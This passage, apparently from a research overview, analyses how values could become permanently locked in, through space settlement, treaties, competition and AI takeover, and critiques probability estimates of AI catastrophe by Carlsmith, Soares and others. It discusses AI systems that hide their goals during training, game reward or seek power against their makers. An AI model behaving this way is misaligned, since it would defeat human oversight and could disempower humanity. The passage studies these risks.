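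MacAskill thinks space is the most plausible place for this to happen. If a star system is very hard to conquer, whoever claims it first could keep it indefinitely. The groups that are strongest when settlement begins will get the most if stars belong to whoever claims them first, and the richest groups will if governments auction them. Owners could still trade, but what each ended up with would depend heavily on what it had to offer at the start. The division could also come early. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

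It is unclear whether defenders will have this advantage. Assadi points out that the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another, but only after tens of billions of years.

### Fixed shares and fixed values

A settlement that fixes who owns what also fixes values only if the owners' values stay the same. Suppose ten value systems could each still prevail in the long run. If A and B are machines with different unchanging goals, and they divide everything between them, two of the ten will determine the future and the other eight will have no influence. This is global value lock-in, though neither machine rules the other. If A and B are democracies, the border between them may last a million years while the values of voters on both sides keep changing.

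Values can also become fixed one territory at a time. MacAskill notes that a country could use AI to lock in its values at home, and that those values would last if the country kept a stable share of world power. If a hundred countries did this, the future would be far more varied than under one ruler, but newcomers and dissenters could do just as little to change it.

How much an agreement fixes also depends on its terms. Forethought's paper suggests that early agreements could cover only who owns resources and leave open how the owners use them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, however, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority might ban activities that it cares little about but a minority values highly. A treaty that made such a ban permanent would fix values even if every group kept its share of the stars.

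Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gave up most of his resources. Whether or not he gave in, Bob would probably think the world was worse than if Alice had never existed. A permanent settlement would preserve whatever she had extorted. They are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

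**Parties left out.** A gets 58 units in the example because it could probably win a war. Someone who can neither fight nor trade gets something only if one of the bargainers cares about them. For example, if improving the lives of digital minds requires few resources, a minority that cares about those minds could offer everyone else something in return for treating them well. But when only a few actors hold power, it is less likely that any of them belongs to such a minority.

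A treaty among all of today's powers doesn't bind a machine built next century or a colony that breaks away. The signatories must either give each newcomer a share, which means renegotiating the treaty, or stop newcomers from becoming powerful, which requires much of the policing that a single ruler would do. In a defense-dominant world, newcomers pose less danger, but everything may already have an owner when they arrive.

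In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought's paper warns that people could make similar mistakes with early claims to space. It suggests barring anyone from committing more than, say, 10 percent of their future claims, and says a wiser AI system could later cancel deals that were clearly foolish when people made them.

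Renegotiation can also keep the future open. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. An agreement about space might similarly cover only what people could use in the next 20 years. But if one side has become stronger by the time the agreement expires, it will demand better terms. Both sides may therefore race to gain strength before the deadline, and a side that expects to be weaker by then may prefer to fight at once. A permanent treaty would avoid this danger, but the parties couldn't correct its mistakes later.

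The parties' best chance of a fair division may come early, because once one side knows it will win, it has little reason to share. Cautious rivals therefore have a strong motive to make a lasting bargain before they have thought carefully about what they want.

### Competition that selects values

Lasting values could also emerge without any agreement. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill's book mixes up takeover by one power with competition in a stable environment, where the values that help their holders spread become the most common without anyone taking over.

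Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a world that competition has driven in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. In space, groups that use all their resources to expand might similarly outgrow groups that use some for art or comfort.

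A small difference in growth rates would be enough for one group to end up with nearly all resources. Suppose a group holds 1 percent of all resources and grows by 2 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 1 percent. After about 930 years, the group would hold 99 percent. A million years would leave ample time for such selection, provided there was still room to grow and the others neither copied the group nor stopped it.

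Whether the winning values would then last depends on whether the conditions that favored them persist. Assadi points out that when technology changes quickly, different practices may gain the advantage before any one of them has spread everywhere. If progress slowed, one of them would have time to do so. A group with other values might also survive by competing as hard as everyone else until it was safe, then pursuing what it really wanted. If AI systems with different final goals are equally good at growing, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think possible, competition might select for patience and skill without favoring any particular final goals.

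Under the uncertainty test, competition counts as a route to lock-in only if chance or early decisions determine which values win, for instance by making one group the first to reach the stars. Otherwise the result would have been predictable from the start.

Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. All three can also produce lock-in, through a single ruler, a lasting treaty, or an initial division of resources that becomes permanent. MacAskill accepts part of this problem, which he calls the *lock-in paradox*. He argues that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He suggests, for example, international rules that stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating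 a market.

Hanson thinks this remedy is more dangerous than the competition it would restrain. He expects competition to make values converge only in the long run, and guesses that they will converge much faster if central organizations gain the power to regulate competition. His concern is reasonable for an authority that can decide which values may compete, but it applies less to a treaty that only limits how fast any group may claim new territory. That treaty would still need an enforcer strong enough to stop the fastest-growing group, and the signatories would have to keep the enforcer from using its strength for anything else.

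## How the premises combine into one probability

A single agent that protects its goals can lead to lock-in only if six premises are true. The first is that some capable agent has a reason to keep its final goals and acts competently on that reason. The other five, about threat, cost, power, scope and duration, must all hold for that same agent. The probability that all six are true depends on how likely each one is and on how they affect one another.

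### Multiplying the steps

An argument is *conjunctive* if its conclusion requires every step to be true. Such a conclusion can't be more likely than its least likely step. If control has a 10 percent chance of lasting millions of years, this route has at most a 10 percent chance of leading to lock-in.

Steps are independent if learning that some are true doesn't change the probability of the others. The chance that all of them are true is then the product of their separate probabilities. Six independent steps at 50 percent each give 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6 percent. The result is about 26 percent if each step is at 80 percent, and about 53 percent if each is at 90 percent.

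If the premises are not independent, each factor in the product must be the probability of a premise given that all the earlier ones are true. Suppose the starting point is 50 percent likely and each of the five later premises is 80 percent likely given those before it. The probability that all of them are true is then 0.5 × 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 16 percent.

This is ten times the earlier figure of 1.6 percent, yet each premise could be 50 percent likely on its own in both cases. We therefore learn little about the conclusion's probability from knowing that each premise is 50 percent likely. The conclusion's probability could be zero if two premises exclude each other, or as high as 50 percent if all six are true or false together.

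### Premises that rise and fall together

An agent close to dominance needs to risk less to achieve it, so whatever makes the power premise true also tends to make the cost premise true. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, and if it is slow, each has a 20 percent chance. Each is then 50 percent likely overall, and multiplying the two probabilities as if the premises were independent gives 25 percent. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 34 percent.

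The threat and duration premises are connected through internal drift. If an agent's own learning is likely to change its goals, its surroundings aren't the main threat to them, and the values it imposes probably won't last. Using the same figures as before, each premise is 80 percent likely if drift is easy to prevent and 20 percent likely if it is hard, so the chance that both hold is again 34 percent. If the starting point and the scope premise are independent and each 50 percent likely, the whole route has a probability of 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 2.9 percent, almost twice the original figure. If one underlying factor affected all six steps in this way, the probability would be about 13 percent.

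Dependence between the premises can also make their joint probability lower than the product of their separate probabilities. Control may be the best defense for a desperate agent that is too weak to win, while a strong agent may have good alternatives. Suppose half of all agents are weak, with an 80 percent chance of satisfying the cost premise and no chance of satisfying the power premise. The other half are strong, with a 20 percent chance for cost and a 60 percent chance for power. The averages across all agents are 50 percent for cost and 30 percent for power. Multiplying them gives 15 percent, but only 6 percent of agents satisfy both premises. Whether the two premises become more likely together therefore depends on whether growing strength reduces the drawbacks of control faster than it improves the alternatives.

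### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps |
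|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
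| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The first step would probably get a higher probability today, since several forecasters now expect such systems within a few years. Raising it to 95 percent and leaving the rest unchanged would bring the product to 7.5 percent.

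Carlsmith warns that the numbers are unstable. Low and high guesses for each step gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also considers the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

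*Dissolving AI Risk*, by Bates, gives the premises ranges instead of single figures and reaches a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Bates argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty is this large. For example, suppose each of six premises is equally likely to deserve a probability of 10 percent or 90 percent. The average product is 1.6 percent, but the typical product, with three premises of each kind, is only 0.07 percent. A person deciding how much to spend on prevention should still use the average, because it includes the rare cases in which the danger is large.

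*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more generally to relying on such numbers. Carlsmith thinks rough numbers are still better than phrases like "significant risk" because they let people see where they disagree. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but a much weaker one for basing a law on them.

Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems disempower humanity by seeking power their makers did not intend them to have, which differs from the probability of lock-in through goal preservation. His argument allows many systems to disempower humanity together, so no single agent has to dominate the others. The systems may want power for any reason, whether or not anyone threatens their goals. The requirement that the power be unintended excludes an AI that loyally helps a dictator fix the world's values.

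Carlsmith's six steps also lead to a different outcome from global value lock-in. All six could be true without lock-in if AI systems permanently took power from humans and their own values then kept changing. A lock-in that began in 2100 would come too late to count in his estimate.

### The objection to multiplying many stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each stage and put his chance of winning the nomination at 2 percent. After Trump passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

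Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this case to show how a long list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. People often judge the later stages by what they believe now, instead of what they would believe if the earlier stages had surprised them by happening. They may also overlook other ways to reach the same result. They tend to avoid probabilities near 100 percent, so every extra stage lowers the product.

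The argument from goal preservation is vulnerable to this mistake. A writer could merge the threat and cost premises into the single premise that control is the agent's best defense. If the premises are independent and each gets 50 percent, going from six premises to five raises the result from 1.6 percent to 3.1 percent, although nothing about the world has changed. One remedy is to check that the probabilities of the two parts multiply to the probability of the merged premise. If the merged premise gets 50 percent, for example, the parts could get 71 percent each.

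Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages goes too far. A commenter on the post recalls that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, reasoned this way all the time. Carlsmith points out that some predictions do require several unlikely things, such as someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Shortening the list of premises can hide such requirements. The route through goal preservation also has several real requirements, since any one of its premises could fail while the others held.

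In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares applies Yudkowsky's objection to Carlsmith's report. Even odds on every step would give 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between these figures, and Soares suspects that it comes mostly from the method of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps.

Carlsmith had also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that listing more steps lowers the total, because he already knew the answer from the longer version. Soares's figures for the three steps were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. When he quickly assigned figures to all six steps, he got 69 percent, so the longer list lowered the total even for someone watching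 for the effect.

### Many routes to disaster, or many routes to survival

Soares also argues that disaster can happen in many ways, while survival requires many things to go right. His example has three requirements for survival: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Multiplying their probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent gives humanity only a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three. For instance, a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem.

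In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares gives a longer list of requirements for survival. Someone must find a workable plan for using advanced AI safely, researchers must solve the technical problems in time, and the organizations involved must recognize a real solution and keep their methods from leaking. He accepts that these requirements are correlated, since a civilization competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate probabilities, but he still puts the chance of disaster above 90 percent.

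Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, instead ask how humanity might survive powerful AI over the next few thousand years. They describe four possibilities:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
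- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any systems that would destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of each safeguard's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these chances is 50 percent, the chance of destruction is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25 percent. If each is 90 percent, the chance of destruction is about 66 percent, and if each is 10 percent, it is 1 in 10,000.

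This approach requires optimists to say what they are relying on. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus will happen. To estimate the risk of destruction at 5 percent or less, they must also believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75 percent of the time if neither plateau happens.

The result still depends on how many stories are listed. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that the four stories neglect worlds with many superhuman AI systems, in which well-behaved systems might restrain the others. A fifth story with a 50 percent chance of coming true would lower the risk from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent. Dung concludes that the survival-story method gives an upper bound on the risk and that multiplying the probabilities of the premises in an argument for catastrophe gives a lower bound,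 so researchers should use both.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the extra story and agree in principle that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare their estimate to judging how likely a friend is to come to a party. You may not have thought of every reason the friend could stay away, but you probably know the main ones. The comparison is less convincing for extremely powerful AI because people have never seen a civilization deal with it, whereas they have seen many friends skip parties.

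Both bounds also assume that the probabilities of the listed premises are accurate. If someone overestimates the probability of each premise in an argument for catastrophe, the product can be higher than the true risk.

### Other routes to lock-in

A low figure for the route through goal preservation leaves open how likely lock-in is overall, because lock-in can happen in several other ways:

- An AI agent seizes control to get resources for its goal, even though nobody threatens that goal.
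- A human ruler, or a small group, uses obedient AI systems to take power and keep it.
- Several powers make a lasting bargain, or each keeps its share because attacking the others is too hard.
- People fix the values of their successors, or their own, without anyone ruling the world.
- Competition or unplanned drift carries values somewhere nobody chose, and they settle there once conditions stop changing.

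In his Forethought essay, MacAskill illustrates the danger from human rulers by imagining Stalin uploading his mind or training a close imitation of it. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Stalin's wish to rule would have been enough of a motive, whether or not anyone threatened to change his values.

On the route through successors, MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when younger generations with better ideas replace older ones that die out. Moral progress may depend on the same process. If parents and AI developers could choose the values of every new being, they might preserve the moral views of their time without intending to stop progress.

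Suppose the route through goal preservation has a 3 percent chance of leading to lock-in and each of the five others has a 7 percent chance. If the six routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to lock-in is 1 − 0.97 × 0.93<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent. Completely refuting the goal-preservation route would lower the total only to about 30 percent.

This calculation can mislead in the opposite direction from Silver's. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how a long list of alternatives can make an event look too likely. If someone split each of the five other routes into three and gave each part 7 percent because that still seemed modest, the total would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

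The routes may also share assumptions. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* examines two common stories, one about an AI that hides its real goals during training and one about an AI that learns to maximize reward. Both assume that training produces systems that plan to bring about outcomes they prefer, so evidence against this assumption would weaken both stories. Similarly, most of the routes to lock-in require values or institutions to stay stable for millions of years, so those routes all fail if such stability is impossible.

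Some measures against one route make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting advanced models to governments and other trusted parties. This may help prevent some disasters, but it also concentrates power. A government that kept every AI agent too weak to take over might then find it easier to lock in its own values.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who intends it: states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody. They point out that humanity must prevent all five to survive. Lock-in can likewise be intended by different actors or by nobody, and keeping the future open requires avoiding every route to it. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that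 an existential catastrophe is about as likely if humans keep control of AGI as if they lose it. Lock-in and catastrophe are different outcomes, but the estimate is another reason not to treat rogue AI as the only danger.

### MacAskill's estimate of the shrinking range of futures

In 2025, MacAskill estimated that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover, so his estimate covers many of these routes together.

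Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. It is the average squared distance between each outcome and the average outcome. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The average is 50 and both outcomes are 50 away from it, so the variance is 50<sup>2</sup>, or 2,500. If it fell by a third, it would be about 1,667.

Very different centuries could produce this one-third fall in expected variance. In one, events are certain to shift the odds between the two futures from 50–50 to about 79–21 one way or the other. In another, events have a one-in-three chance of settling the matter completely and a two-in-three chance of changing nothing. Complete lock-in has no chance of happening in the first case and a one-in-three chance in the second, so MacAskill's figure does not mean that lock-in has a one-in-three probability.

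This variance is also in how good the future is, whichever values govern it. If two rival empires would produce equally good futures, a war that decided which one ruled forever would lock in values without reducing the variance. Extinction can reduce the variance even though no powerful actor's values survive.

MacAskill argues that human extinction would determine less about the long-term future than many people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization. Even if no species on Earth did, he gives about a 50 percent chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe.

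The essay explains how each cause could have lasting effects, but not how he arrived at his estimate of one third. The estimate is best read as one informed person's judgment of how much this century could decide. The essay gives no separate figure for an agent that takes control to protect its goals.
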